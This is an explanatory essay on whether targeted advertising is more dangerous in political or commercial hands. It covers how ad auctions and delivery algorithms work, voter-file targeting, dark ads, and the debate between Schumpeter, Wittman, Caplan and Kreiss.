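# Is targeted advertising more dangerous in political or in commercial hands?

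## How targeted advertising works and who buys it

Targeted advertising is paid messaging in which advertisers use data about people to choose who sees it. Unlike a poster, which anyone walking past can see, a targeted ad might reach only women over forty in one city who have looked at running shoes this month, and their neighbours may never know it ran. Google and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, run the largest markets for it. Shops, banks and game makers buy it to sell things. Political parties and campaign groups buy it to win votes, raise money or shift opinion, and governments and charities buy it to get people to have vaccinations or stop smoking.

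Privacy scholars concentrated for years on what companies could do to consumers, according to *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019). Attention shifted to elections after 2016, when the data firm Cambridge Analytica was accused of profiling voters in several countries and aiming ads at their "inner demons". Campaigns had been using such methods for over a decade, as a 2019 opinion article in the British online magazine UnHerd pointed out, and a consultant had boasted of how they helped Barack Obama. Outrage came when Donald Trump's campaign and the Brexit campaign Vote Leave adopted these methods.

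### From the advertiser's goal to the screen

An advertiser on Meta first chooses a goal, such as reaching many people or getting purchases. It then defines an audience, sets a budget and a bid, and supplies the ad, as Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*. Four of the five work for Meta, one of them part-time. The goal affects who sees the ad, because the platform looks for people likely to take the chosen action. PPC Land's *Explaining Advantage+* (2026), an advertising trade-press guide, records the complaint that when the goal is clicks, ads drift towards older people who click on a lot of things.

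The simplest way to choose an audience is by traits such as age, location and interests, some of which the platform infers from what people do online. According to Meta's *Audiences Overview*, the advertiser can also upload a customer list, which may hold email addresses, phone numbers, names and dates of birth, or use code that Meta supplies to build a list of people who visited its website. It can also ask for people who resemble those on a list, which Meta calls a "lookalike audience". Google's *Use Lookalike segments to grow your audience* describes a similar product, with a choice of narrow, balanced or broad resemblance. List targeting covers uploaded lists, website visitors and lookalikes.

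Each time a person is due to see an ad, the platform holds an auction among the ads whose audience includes that person. According to Instagram's help pages, each ad's score combines the advertiser's bid, the estimated chance that the person will do what the advertiser wants, and the ad's quality, which is rated lower when people hide the ad or its language is sensational. The ad with the highest score wins, even if another advertiser bid more. Suppose a bicycle shop bids $40 for a sale, and the platform estimates a one-in-1,000 chance that a given person will buy. Leaving quality aside, showing that person the ad is worth 4 cents. If a shoe shop bids $20 but has a one-in-250 chance with the same person, showing its ad is worth 8 cents, so the shoe ad appears. Google's display auction also ranks ads by bid, goal and quality, according to Google's *About the Display Network ad auction*.

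An advertiser's budget rarely covers everyone in its chosen audience, so Facebook picks which of them will see the ad. According to *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024), this choice serves both the advertiser's goal and Facebook's own, such as keeping people on the site for longer. The software that chooses, called the delivery algorithm, thereby also sets the price of reaching each person. It relies on predictions, which it revises as people click the ad, hide it or buy something. Meta's documentation puts this learning phase at about 50 of the responses the advertiser wants within seven days, according to Jon Loomer's *Is the Learning Phase 10 or 50 Events?*, a post on a specialist advertising blog.

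All this can send different messages to different people without anyone planning it. Burtch and colleagues examined 181,890 A/B tests, in which an advertiser compares versions of a campaign on randomly divided groups. The versions often reached different kinds of people, and 22% of the measured differences exceeded a fifth of a standard deviation, a common threshold for a difference worth noticing. Part of this came from advertisers, who often used different settings for different versions. The differences vanished in the 20 tests whose versions shared a tightly fixed set-up, but such tests are rare. Microtargeting, in the strict sense, means writing a separate message for each small group. An advertiser can get close to that by uploading several versions and leaving the delivery algorithm to distribute them, without any theory of who should see which.

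Many advertisers now leave even more to the platform. According to PPC Land, an advertiser using Meta's Advantage+ settings supplies a goal, a budget, a country and some images and text, and the system decides who sees which version and at what price. By the second quarter of 2026, these campaigns were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of more than $75 billion. Meta's *Advantage+ audience* explains that advertisers can still set firm limits on location, minimum age and language, and exclude lists of people, but that the system treats their other audience choices as suggestions.

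### The same campaign for a shop and for a candidate

Imagine that the bicycle shop and a candidate for mayor in the same American city each have $5,000 to spend on Facebook.

The shop picks purchases as its goal. It uploads the email addresses of past customers, asks for a lookalike audience, and adds people who put a bicycle in the online basket and then left. Its ad goes into the auctions, and the code on its website reports each sale to Meta, which uses the data to improve its predictions. The campaign has no end date. After a few weeks the owner has a figure for what each sale costs and can double the budget or stop. Meta is measuring what the shop wants, which is sales, but the figure may make the ads look more effective than they are. PPC Land cites a test in which Advantage+ produced only 17% of the responses that Meta credited to it.

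The candidate follows the same steps with a different list. American states keep registers of voters, which campaigns use to build voter files containing names, addresses, which elections each person voted in (but not how they voted) and, in many states, party registration. Campaigns then add data from commercial brokers and their own supporters. British parties do the same with the electoral roll. According to UnHerd, the campaigner Matthew Rice found that the Liberal Democrats' data on him included a 15% chance of voting for them, a 77% chance of voting Remain in a second Brexit referendum, and some forty other scores. Campaigns rely heavily on lists. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, used Meta's internal data for the six weeks before the 2020 American election and found that 62% of the political ads that its Facebook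 control group saw were list-targeted.

The candidate's campaign differs most from the shop's in its goal. The ballot is secret, so nobody can report a vote back to Meta, and the campaign has to choose a goal that the platform can measure, such as a donation, an email address or a video watched to the end. In the data that Allcott and colleagues analysed, 46% of the presidential ads that people saw asked for donations, 26% tried to persuade, 17% collected personal details and 5.5% sold merchandise. Much political advertising therefore has an immediate aim similar to a shop's. When the aim is to change minds, the system optimises for a proxy, and a person who watches a whole video about bus fares may already have decided how to vote.

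Political campaigns also face a fixed deadline. A shop that has a bad week can try again the next, but a candidate who launches a new ad six days before the election may reach polling day before the learning phase ends.

The delivery algorithm can skew the audience for both political and commercial ads. In *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media*, Bär, Corso and colleagues (2026) studied more than 110,000 Facebook and Instagram ads from the 2024 European Parliament elections that did not target by gender. The gap between the male and female shares of the audience was 6.2 percentage points wider for populist parties' ads than for other parties', or about three extra men in every hundred viewers. The researchers suspect the algorithm because the comparison allowed for the ads' content, timing, targeted ages and country, but they could observe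 only who saw the ads, not how the system chose those viewers. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reviews audits that found the same pattern in commercial ads, with delivery skewed by gender and race even where the targeting was neutral. Delivery can also affect what campaigns pay. *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2019) reports that it cost less for campaign ads to reach people who shared the candidate's politics than people who did not.

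The candidate and the shop also face different rules. Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* requires the candidate, but not the shop, to pass an authorisation check and print a "Paid for by" line on the ad. In the United States, Meta's *Special Ad Categories* bars advertisers of housing, jobs and financial products from choosing a gender, a postcode or a lookalike audience, a restriction that grew out of a legal settlement over discrimination. Political ads also carry a category label, but it doesn't limit their audience options. The candidate could therefore aim an ad at women in one neighbourhood of the imaginary city, while a landlord could not. In the European Union the candidate could not advertise on Facebook at all, because Meta stopped accepting political ads there in October 2025. Its limits on housing, job and financial ads apply in Europe too.

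### Three kinds of advertiser

A political advertiser is a candidate, party or group that pays to influence an election or public policy. A commercial advertiser is a business that pays to sell a product or service. A public advertiser is a government body or charity that pays to change behaviour for a stated public good, such as a health department promoting vaccination. Under Meta's European ban, election authorities, which are public advertisers, may still run ads about when, where and how to vote.

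An ad's category depends on what the buyer is using it to do, so one organisation can fall into more than one category. An oil company is a commercial advertiser when it sells petrol and a political one when it pays for ads against a fuel tax. A charity that urges people to stop smoking is a public advertiser, but it becomes a political one if it campaigns for a higher duty on cigarettes. The exact limits of the political category are legally disputed. Platforms define it broadly, and Meta's definition includes ads about any "social issue".

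### Persuasion, manipulation and danger

Susser and colleagues define persuasion as offering people reasons they can evaluate, and coercion as closing off their other options. Manipulation is influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making, such as a fear, a craving or a habit of following the crowd, instead of giving reasons. The bicycle shop persuades if it advertises a helmet by describing how it performed in crash tests. It manipulates if it shows pictures of a crash to parents whose child has just left hospital, because the data mark them as frightened. The candidate has the same choice between publishing a plan for policing and sending burglary footage to people a model scores as anxious.

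Susser and colleagues add that influence must be hidden to count as manipulation. They argue that people who notice an attempt to influence them can take it into account and so stay in control of their decision. Other philosophers count open guilt-tripping and temptation as manipulation too. The disagreement matters for advertising because its influence is usually half hidden. A "sponsored" label identifies a message as an ad but doesn't explain why this person is seeing it, and Instagram's "Why you're seeing this ad" feature gives only some of the reasons. The broader definition doesn't require deciding how much concealment is enough.

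Influence can be manipulative even when its purpose is good. Susser and colleagues discuss a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level so that people will take it without thinking. They judge this plausibly manipulative but add that the benefit might justify it. Public advertisers are often in the same position, using arguably manipulative methods for a beneficial purpose.

Whether a way of influencing people is wrong is a separate question from how much damage it is likely to do. A cruelly manipulative ad is wrong even if it changes nobody's behaviour and does almost no harm, while an honest ad full of reasons can persuade a million people to make an investment that ruins them. People arguing about political and commercial targeting often confuse the two questions, usually by showing that a technique is objectionable and then assuming that it works.

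The danger of targeted advertising depends on the damage it does, which has four parts. The first is how many people it affects. The second is how badly it affects them. A shift of half a percentage point of the vote changes the result only in a close election, while a gambling ad may lead a few viewers to lose their homes and have no effect on most of the others. The third is who is harmed. Harm to people other than the one persuaded is called a spillover, and both political and commercial advertising can cause it, because a mayor also governs people who voted for someone else and a gambler's debts also affect the family. The fourth is whether anyone can notice the harm and undo it. A customer can return a disappointing bicycle, but a city keeps its mayor until the next election. Dark ads, which only the people they target can see, make harm harder to notice because rivals and journalists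 cannot answer claims that never reach them.

On these measures, there are three main views on whether political or commercial targeting is more dangerous. Some people think political targeting is worse because the winner of an election governs everyone, including people who never saw an ad. Others think commercial targeting is worse because companies aim far more ads at far more people, all year round, and can profit directly from their weaknesses. A third group thinks the advertiser doesn't matter because the danger comes from the data, the technique and the delivery algorithm, which are much the same whoever pays.

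## The case that political targeting is more dangerous

The main argument for this view is older than online advertising. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, the economist Schumpeter (1942) observed that politicians and pressure groups shape opinion much as companies sell goods. Both appeal to the subconscious, attach pleasant or unpleasant associations to things, and repeat claims until people accept them. The digital director of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign made a similar comparison, saying that online political targeting was what commercial advertisers already did, under a fancier name (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Möller and colleagues, 2025, *Online Political Microtargeting*, an article that dates from 2018).

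Schumpeter argued that consumers can correct mistakes caused by advertising more easily than voters can. A smoker may buy a bad cigarette because of the pretty woman in the ad, but will sooner or later switch brands. The public cannot try out most major policies at its leisure and at moderate cost, and a policy's effects are harder to judge than a cigarette's.

A political promise can be harder to check than a claim about a product. Someone who buys a bicycle with bad gears finds out on the first hill. But if a candidate for mayor wins by promising that lower bus fares will revive the city centre, and several shops have closed two years later, the fares may have failed, or they may have kept other shops open through a recession. Nobody can run the same two years again under the other candidate to find out.

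People also get better at buying with practice. Schumpeter thought that advertisers could rarely fool housewives about food or clothes, because experience had taught them what they wanted. National politics offers little such practice. He compared it with bridge, where every mistake shows at once and counts against the player who made it, and concluded that the typical citizen puts less disciplined effort into a political problem than into a card game. He thought this was because nothing depends on the citizen getting the answer right, not because of a lack of intelligence or information. Even a lawyer who picks apart a legal brief, he argued, will read the political claims in a newspaper with almost none of the same care.

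He allowed for exceptions. People judge local affairs better than national ones, and they respond promptly to policies that put money in their pockets, though they often misjudge their own long-run interests. Experience can also fail to teach people in private life, as with his example of generations who suffered from poor hygiene without linking their illnesses to their habits. Cigarettes are an awkward example for the same reason, since a smoker can taste stale tobacco but can't detect the risk of cancer. The argument therefore works best as a contrast between choices whose results show quickly and choices whose results don't. Politics has more of the second kind, but commerce has some too.

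### One result for everyone

The marketing scholars Lock and Harris (1996), in *Political marketing*, listed seven ways in which choosing a party differs from buying a product. They wanted to show that marketing methods don't transfer directly to politics, but several of the differences also make a bad political choice more harmful than a bad purchase.

One argument is that an election makes a single choice for everyone. A cyclist can buy a rival brand if she prefers it, but a voter who prefers the losing candidate still gets the winner. Under the British electoral system the winner also takes everything, and the closest business equivalent that Lock and Harris could find was bidding for the monopoly on running the National Lottery. Someone who likes a candidate's bus policy but dislikes her policing plan also has to vote for both or neither, so an ad that mentions only buses can win a vote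 for the policing plan too. Voters then have to live with the winner's whole set of policies until the next election.

Lock and Harris also pointed out that nearly everyone votes on the same day. A false campaign claim therefore only has to hold up until the polls close, whereas a company that misleads its customers has to go on selling after the first of them complain.

These differences are greatest in two-party systems. Where several parties share power, a small gain in votes may bring one more seat in a coalition instead of control of the government. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues suggest that microtargeting may make less sense in such systems.

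An election result applies to everyone, so misleading political ads can harm many people who didn't believe them. Suppose such ads win over 600 voters, each from a different household, in a city of 100,000 households. If those votes decide the election and the new mayor's policies cost every household $200 a year, the city loses $20 million a year. The 600 households that believed the ads pay $120,000 of that, or 0.6%. The rest falls on people who saw through the ads, never saw them or didn't vote. If the bicycle shop misled 600 customers into overpaying by $200 each, those customers would bear almost all of the $120,000 loss.

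Voters also have less reason than shoppers to check an ad's claims. Someone who spends an evening reading bicycle reviews keeps the whole benefit of a better bicycle, but the benefit of an evening spent studying the city budget is shared with everyone else, and one vote will almost never decide the result. Schumpeter described the electorate as an "unworkable committee" whose members feel little responsibility for what it decides.

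The usual reasoning about markets gives strong grounds for worrying more about political targeting. In *The Market for Goods and the Market for Ideas* (1974), the economist Ronald Coase described a double standard in which people thought consumers too ill-informed to choose goods without government protection, yet trusted them to choose well between competing opinions. Coase argued that if spillovers, unequal knowledge and misleading appeal justify intervening in the market for goods, they justify it at least as strongly in the market for ideas. But the double standard also rested on distrust of governments as judges of ideas, which is a reason to hesitate over government intervention even if political deception does more harm.

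The example depends on the 600 votes deciding the election. If all 600 switched from the rival, they would change the result only if the rival would otherwise have won by fewer than 1,200 votes. In a city where the winner leads by 10,000, the same ads would do the public almost no harm. Unlike commercial deception, which does harm with each sale, political deception usually has no effect on who governs but occasionally has a very large one.

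### Promises that other voters never see

Saunders (2020), a philosopher, begins *Dark Advertising and the Democratic Process* with the higher stakes of politics, since electing a government matters more than buying a phone charger. He then asks what is wrong with dark ads in particular. His main example is Vote Leave, which spent about 98% of its marketing budget on digital advertising. Its director, Dominic Cummings, later wrote that people in the advertising industry were sure the campaign had blundered, because they couldn't see what it was doing.

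Saunders lists five complaints about targeted political ads. The ads bypass the national conversation, journalists struggle to track them, they undermine the competition between ideas, and opponents cannot challenge or fact-check them. Over the long run, they may also divide the electorate and leave some groups out of politics, because campaigns have no reason to contact people who seem unlikely to vote.

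*Voter preferences, voter manipulation, voter analytics* (Burkell and Regan, 2019) cites a newspaper report's comparison of two presidential campaigns. Lyndon Johnson's 1964 "Daisy" television ad, which cut from a small girl to a nuclear explosion, set off a public argument. In 2016 the Trump campaign ran 50,000 to 60,000 versions of its online ads a day, so there was no single ad to argue about.

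Saunders argues from these complaints that healthier public discussion makes for a healthier democracy, and that dark ads make the discussion less healthy. He considers a stronger claim, that democracy cannot exist without public discussion, but rejects it because of a thought experiment he calls "Democracy 2.0". In this imaginary country, several parties have equal funding and thoughtful, well-informed policies, and none deceives or manipulates anyone. All campaigning happens online and in private. Each citizen reads what the parties send and votes according to their own interests and values.

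Saunders then considers three objections to the example. The first is that it makes citizens too passive, and he replies that the parties could correspond with each citizen individually, supervised by a regulator. The second is that people would lose touch with how others live, and he replies that the material could convey other people's experiences. The third is that citizens would deal only with parties and never with one another. He accepts that this falls short of an ideal democracy but thinks it would still be a democracy.

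One argument against dark political ads, which only their targets see, is that public discussion matters because some parties have more money than others and some lie, and open argument is one of the main protections against both. On this account, the danger of a dark ad depends on how much deception there is to catch and whether anything else would catch it. This concern also applies to commerce, since a false claim for a diet pill escapes scrutiny if only dieters see it. The concern that targeting weakens the national conversation is specific to politics, because a shop that makes private offers to its customers takes nothing away from a discussion the public needs to have.

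Dark ads also let a party make different promises to different people. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues describe a politician whose data suggest that Alice dislikes immigrants and that Bob is more progressive. Alice sees an ad promising to curb immigration, and Bob sees one promising to fight discrimination against immigrants at work. Unemployed people read that their benefits will rise, while people who care mainly about tax read that nobody will be able to claim welfare for more than a year. The politician could keep all four promises, but each voter sees what looks like a different one-issue party.

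Telling different voters different things undermines the mandate an election is supposed to give. Saunders borrows a distinction from the political theorists Robert Goodin and Michael Saward between a mandate to rule, the right to hold office, and a policy mandate, the right to carry out particular policies that voters endorsed. In their example, a party wins half its votes by hinting at racist policies and the other half from people who would reject such policies. The party may govern, but it cannot claim that the voters chose either course. The philosopher Jennifer Saul goes further, arguing that if many people vote on a single issue and the party told them contradictory things about it, its right to govern is also in doubt.

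Unlike an elected government, a shop doesn't need a mandate. It can praise a bicycle's speed to one customer and its comfort to another, and it doesn't matter if they buy it for different reasons.

Long before the internet, as Saunders acknowledges, politicians who toured by train could tell each town something different and trust that the local newspapers would never compare their reports. He thinks online targeting differs in degree, because campaigns now know far more about each voter and can divide the electorate more finely.

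Targeted political advertising can mislead voters even when every argument in it is sound. In *A Too Intimate Internet*, the philosopher Mitchell (2024) imagines a candidate called Peter who uses only sound arguments and sends each voter the ones most likely to persuade that person. Listeners normally assume that a speaker hasn't left out anything important, so Peter's voters think they have seen his whole case when they have seen only a selection. Mitchell adds that the same holds for companies and charities that choose their audiences this way. If he is right, all three can wrong people through selective honesty, but it does more damage in politics because the voter is choosing everything the candidate stands for, including the parts that Peter left out.

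### Polarisation and the voter's own judgement

Two further arguments hold that political targeting can harm a democracy even if every claim in the ads is true.

In *A Polarization-Containing Ethics of Campaign Advertising*, the philosopher Mráz (2023) writes that election campaigns serve to keep politics competitive, help voters make free and informed choices, and produce promises that voters can later hold the winner to. He argues that a society has a collective duty to protect these functions, and so to contain the kinds of polarisation that threaten them. He calls polarisation "objectionable" when it involves treating legitimate opponents as if they had no right to compete, or treating some social groups as less than equal members of the community. He does not object to sharp disagreement, which can help voters by making the parties' differences clear.

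Much of his paper concerns who should carry out this duty. Candidates cannot do it alone, because they owe it to their supporters to try to win, and restraint may lose the election. Voters have little time. The companies that carry the ads are the last to handle them before they reach the audience. They represent nobody, and they profit from political advertising and to some extent from polarisation. Mráz concludes that they should refuse targeted political ads online. He grants that targeting brings people information relevant to them and helps parties to mobilise supporters. But he doesn't think that labels explaining who was targeted are enough, because a voter would have to study the label on every ad and then find out what the campaign had told everybody else.

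Ordinary commerce has no equivalent to the duty of political opponents to accept one another as legitimate participants in a shared government. The argument is weaker on cause, because Mráz expects targeting to increase polarisation but doesn't measure by how much.

Kreiss and McGregor (2023), in *A review and provocation*, found the evidence linking online platforms to polarisation inconclusive, and noted research in which polarisation rose most among the Americans who used the internet least. They also argue that polarisation can result from a struggle for equality, as when Black Lives Matter provoked a backlash, and that suppressing it for the sake of harmony would protect an unjust arrangement. But they agree that polarisation becomes a problem when opponents stop accepting one another as legitimate or lose faith that elections will be fair. Their criticism therefore does little to undermine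 Mráz's account of the harm, but it leaves open whether targeted ads cause that harm.

Burkell and Regan are concerned with autonomy, a person's ability to reach a decision that is their own. They draw on psychological research suggesting that people often form a preference while deciding, instead of consulting one they already had. Whoever controls the information at that moment can therefore help create the preference. Burkell and Regan mainly criticise psychographic profiling, which infers personality traits such as anxiety from people's behaviour and then adjusts a message's wording, appearance and timing to match.

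In a 2008 experiment, researchers blended a candidate's face very slightly with the viewer's own. People who saw these images supported the candidate more than people who saw the candidate blended with a stranger, and they did not notice the change. Such a message gives viewers no argument to evaluate, so it closely fits the definition of manipulation.

Much of this analysis comes from work on consumers, including the legal scholar Ryan Calo's account of how companies can find and exploit the ways each customer acts irrationally. Burkell and Regan nevertheless call the implications "qualitatively different" in politics. They suggest that manipulated shoppers may lose little, perhaps only the price of an impulse purchase, whereas shifting a small share of voters could decide a close election. They also fear that private, tailored messages will divide the electorate.

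The spillover and polarisation arguments both concern consequences. Exploiting an anxious person's fears is the same wrong whether the aim is to sell a burglar alarm or to win a vote, so the claim that politics is different depends on those two arguments. It also depends on commercial harms being small, which is doubtful for products such as gambling.

### Kreiss's reply

The communication scholar Kreiss (2017), in *Micro-targeting, the quantified persuasion*, thinks that critics have misunderstood both what campaigns do and what voters are like. The journal published his essay, which is about the United States, without peer review.

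His first point is that campaigns find it very hard to change people's minds, because party loyalty determines much of how Americans vote. He relies particularly on the political scientist Eitan Hersh, who studied data from a major supplier to the Democratic Party. Hersh found that campaigns had hundreds of facts about each voter but no reliable way to identify which ones were persuadable. A few public facts, such as party identification, age and whether someone had voted before, predicted votes far better than the rest. Campaigns therefore tended to concentrate on known supporters, since a message sent to the wrong person may help the opponent.

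If so, microtargeting mostly helps parties find their own supporters and get them to volunteer, donate and vote, which are forms of participation that critics of manipulation usually want more of. Meta's data for 2020 fit this account, since far more of the presidential ads that people saw asked for donations than tried to persuade. Campaigns also send negative messages to the other side's supporters, hoping they will stay at home, but Kreiss notes that this can backfire by rallying them behind their candidate.

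His second point is that critics compare real voters with an ideal citizen who studies the policies, weighs the general interest and then chooses. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels call this the "folk theory" of democracy and argue that decades of research contradict it. People mostly vote as members of groups, and campaigns remind them which groups they belong to. Kreiss gives the example of an ad inviting people to wish Hillary Clinton a happy birthday. It contains no argument about policy and would attract few Republicans, but it helps her supporters feel that they belong together. He argues that democracy has always involved parties gathering their own side for a contest, and that targeted ads serve that contest. He suspects that scholars who fear for the public's judgement assume that advertising affects other people more than themselves.

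Burkell and Regan answer that the research showing small effects mostly examined traditional advertising and may underestimate messages fitted to a person's psychology. That is possible, but it is a prediction about better techniques. Kreiss's reply most weakens the autonomy argument as evidence of present damage. If campaigns can rarely identify whom to persuade, they can rarely take over anyone's judgement. The argument still shows that trying to do so is wrong, but this applies equally to companies.

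Schumpeter's argument holds up better because he was attacking the same idealised voter. That voter was part of what he called the "classical doctrine" of democracy, which he thought plainly contrary to fact. The research Kreiss cites does count against Schumpeter's further claim that organised groups can, within very wide limits, create the will of the people, but not against his point about correction. Loyal partisans may be slower than others to notice that a policy has failed because, according to Achen and Bartels, party identity affects how they interpret facts.

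The spillover argument still holds when ads mobilise supporters, but the effect is smaller. Bringing 600 supporters to the polls changes the margin by 600 votes, while converting 600 of the rival's voters changes it by 1,200. The result binds everyone in either case. But those supporters are voting for the candidate they prefer, so the ads may make the result more representative. Problems arise when only one side has good voter lists, or when neither side contacts certain people. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues warn that campaigns may ignore citizens whom they don't expect to vote or whose area they consider safe. If Kreiss's account is right, this is more likely, because a party that concentrates on known supporters has little reason to contact anybody else.

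Kreiss thinks that campaigns appeal to group loyalty far more often than they make contradictory promises to different voters. If he is right, targeted ads seldom destroy a policy mandate. But rivals and journalists couldn't answer a false claim in an ad they cannot see, so there is still a case for making the ads public.

The polarisation argument holds up best, because Kreiss largely shares it. He worries that, in an already divided country, targeted ads will present the other side as crooked and dangerous, compromise as betrayal, and their audience's beliefs as the only legitimate ones. Campaigns would aim such ads at people who already agree with them, so the ads could do harm without persuading anyone to switch parties, and experiments that count only changed votes would miss that harm.

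## The case that commercial targeting is more dangerous

In *The Myth of Democratic Failure* (1995), the economist Donald Wittman argued that a false political ad may fool a minority without doing any harm, because a minority cannot turn its votes into power. On this view, voters have a protection that shoppers lack, although Schumpeter thought voters had fewer chances than shoppers to learn from their mistakes. A business can profit from misleading a few customers, so the rest of the public may want the law to protect those few from companies, even if it leaves politicians alone.

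Wittman wanted to explain why the American Bill of Rights protects political speech more strongly than advertising, a double standard Coase had criticised. Most of his book argues that democracies work about as well as markets, but he thought they dealt better with severe ignorance. Bryan Caplan, an economist who doubts many of the book's assumptions, summarises Wittman's reason in his lecture notes *Wittman's Myth of Democratic Failure*: adding up everyone's votes protects the most clueless people.

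### A thousand people and one false ad

Suppose an ad for a worthless $100 cure fools 50 of a town's 1,000 adults. Those 50 people lose $5,000 between them, and the good judgment of the other 950 does not reduce that loss.

Now suppose the ad supports a candidate for mayor who is losing by 600 votes to 400. If all 50 people switch to her, she still loses by 550 to 450. But if she is losing by 510 to 490, she needs only 11 of them to win by 501 to 499, and all 1,000 people get a mayor who would have lost without the lie.

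Wittman's argument shows that political lies usually do nothing, but they could still do more harm on average than commercial ones. Suppose the wrong mayor costs each resident $100, the price of the cure. The town then loses $100,000 if the ad decides the election and nothing if it doesn't, while the buyers of the cure lose $5,000 for certain. The political ad does more harm on average if more than one such election in 20 is close enough for 50 votes to reverse. The comparison barely changes if each ad fools five people instead of 50. The buyers lose a tenth as much, but the election has to be ten times closer for the ad to decide it, which is about a tenth as likely if small leads of every size are equally common.

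Targeting weakens Wittman's argument further by helping a campaign find the 11 voters it needs. A campaign with no data pays to reach all 1,000 people, including the 490 who already support it. With a voter file, it can leave out its own supporters and its firmest opponents. A reader commenting on Econlib (2005), an economics site where Caplan had discussed the passage, similarly argued that because more Americans were voting for a party regardless of the candidate, fewer swing voters were left to persuade, and misleading ads aimed at them looked like a workable strategy.

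Hersh found that campaigns had no reliable way to identify persuadable voters, which limits this objection, but a campaign can target places more easily than people. Past results and polls show which districts are close. A party fighting many districts can ignore those that split 600 to 400 and spend everything in those that split 510 to 490, where a few votes are far more likely to change the result than in an average election.

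### Caplan's reply

Caplan objected that Wittman is strictly right only if false ads have no effect on the median voter, the person in the middle when everyone is lined up by opinion. A candidate who wins that person's support generally wins a majority. Brainwashing 40% of the population is harmless only if the other 60% are unaffected, which Caplan thought unrealistic.

He then considered a weaker claim that Wittman could make, that false ads do less damage in politics because the median voter is harder to fool than the average one. He rejected that too, because he thought a small, well-informed minority improves the average answer without moving the median. Suppose the right answer to some question is 0, and 900 people in the town answer 10 while the 100 best informed answer 0. The average answer is 9, but the median is still 10, so the informed minority doesn't change the result of a vote.

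In *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, Caplan (2006) compares how economists and the American public answered the same survey questions. Among the public, 47% said that "too many immigrants" was a major reason the economy wasn't doing better, while 80% of economists said it was not a reason at all. Adjusting for income, job security, gender and race narrowed the overall gap between the two groups' beliefs only slightly, and adjusting for party and ideology widened it a little. Caplan concluded that voters' errors don't cancel out, because most people make the same ones.

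The survey measured people's beliefs, not the effect of ads on those beliefs. An ad that repeats what half the public already thinks may change few votes, and the bad policy might have won without it. Caplan's evidence therefore weakens Wittman's general faith in voters more than it weakens his comparison of false ads.

Wittman (2005), in *Reply to Caplan*, answered that consumers would also do badly on the same test. He suggested that their answers on whether homeopathy works or echinacea prevents colds would probably be far from those of medical experts, since people spend at least tens of millions of dollars on worthless cures. He also argued that a false belief matters little if the truth wouldn't change the person's vote. In a 2004 poll, 52% of those who preferred George W. Bush believed that Saddam Hussein had helped to plan the September 11 attacks, but Wittman predicted that Bush's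 strong supporters would still back him after learning otherwise.

Wittman proposed an experiment to settle his disagreement with Caplan. People would choose among four options, and working out which one paid most would take complicated reasoning. In one group, each person would receive the payoff from their own choice, and in the other, everyone would receive the payoff from the majority's choice. Wittman predicted that the majority would choose correctly more often than individuals, and said that if it didn't, he was wrong and Caplan was right. Showing both groups a misleading ad first would directly test his argument about advertising.

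The result of a vote would depend on how many people the ad fooled. If 1,000 people vote independently and each has a 60% chance of choosing correctly, the majority will almost always be right, but if each has a 40% chance, it will almost always be wrong. Majority voting therefore protects people from lies that fool a few of them. It makes lies that fool most of them worse, because the people who weren't fooled also have to live with the result, whereas in a market they could choose not to buy.

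Wittman has since lost much of his optimism. In *Wittman Versus the Last 25 Years of American Democracy*, Caplan describes a conversation in which Wittman was so disillusioned that Caplan ended up defending Wittman's old position against him.

### Few people advertise against a casino

In a two-candidate race, each candidate has a rival who gains from exposing her lies. Caplan's lecture notes give Wittman's example of a politician who takes dirty money and whose opponent therefore has a strong incentive to tell the public. Wittman also observed that negative advertising is much more common in elections than in markets, because one side's loss in an election is the other's gain.

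A rival casino wouldn't pay for ads about gambling debts, because the ads would put off its own customers too. Charities and health departments may pay for such ads, but they earn nothing when a gambler stops, so they depend on donations or taxes.

Glaeser and Ujhelyi (2009), in *Regulating Misinformation*, model firms that can pay to make buyers underestimate how much a product harms their health. They assume that such claims benefit the whole industry, because an ad that makes one cigarette look healthy makes the others look healthy too. In the 1950s, after a magazine article widely publicised the evidence linking smoking to cancer, tobacco companies organised a joint research committee instead of exposing one another. Its scientific director told a television interviewer that nobody had identified any cancer-causing agent in cigarettes. The opposition came from government. The Surgeon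 General, the chief federal public health official, published a report on smoking in 1964, and the broadcasting regulator later required television stations to balance cigarette ads with anti-smoking ones, which gave health campaigners free airtime.

Competition restrains misleading ads in the model because each firm pays the full cost of its own ads but shares the benefit with the others. The more firms there are, the less they spend on misleading people. This effect doesn't depend on rivals correcting the ads, but real rivals do have a reason to answer a lie that favours one brand over another. A helmet maker, for example, will point out that a competitor invented its crash-test results. The lack of an opponent is therefore a problem mainly for claims that suit a whole industry, such as the claim that gambling is harmless fun.

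Political ads can also go unanswered, because a rival cannot reply to a dark ad it never sees. Goldman and Baker (2020) quote the media scholar Siva Vaidhyanathan on the 2016 American election, when hundreds of Russia-based accounts ran ads against Hillary Clinton that only a very specific audience could see. Facebook revealed the ads after the election, too late for her campaign to reply. This is a serious objection, but if platforms published every ad, it would help more in politics than in commerce, because each party would have staff searching its opponent's ads for lies, and fewer people would have a reason to search a casino's ads.

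A rival may also see the lie and choose not to expose it. If most voters share a mistaken belief, as Caplan thinks they do about immigration, a candidate who corrects it loses votes. Two parties competing for those voters then have little reason to correct the belief, much as two competing cigarette companies have little reason to tell smokers about the health risks.

### Advertising without an election day

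A company can keep running the same ad long after an election is over. If the seller of the worthless cure fools 50 buyers in the town every month, the town loses $240,000 over a mayor's four-year term. Even if a political lie were certain to decide the election, the wrong mayor would have to cost each resident more than $240 to do as much damage.

Schumpeter would answer that people get better at buying with practice. Boudreaux (1996), in *Was Your High-School Civics Teacher Right After All?*, a review of Wittman's book, calculates that an American voter has at most nine votes for national office in any six years to express views on tens of thousands of issues. Shoppers make choices every day, one product at a time. Boudreaux compares voting to choosing between a few grocery carts that someone else has already filled. He argues that shoppers choose well only because they can judge each product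 separately and have market prices to guide them, and that voters have neither advantage.

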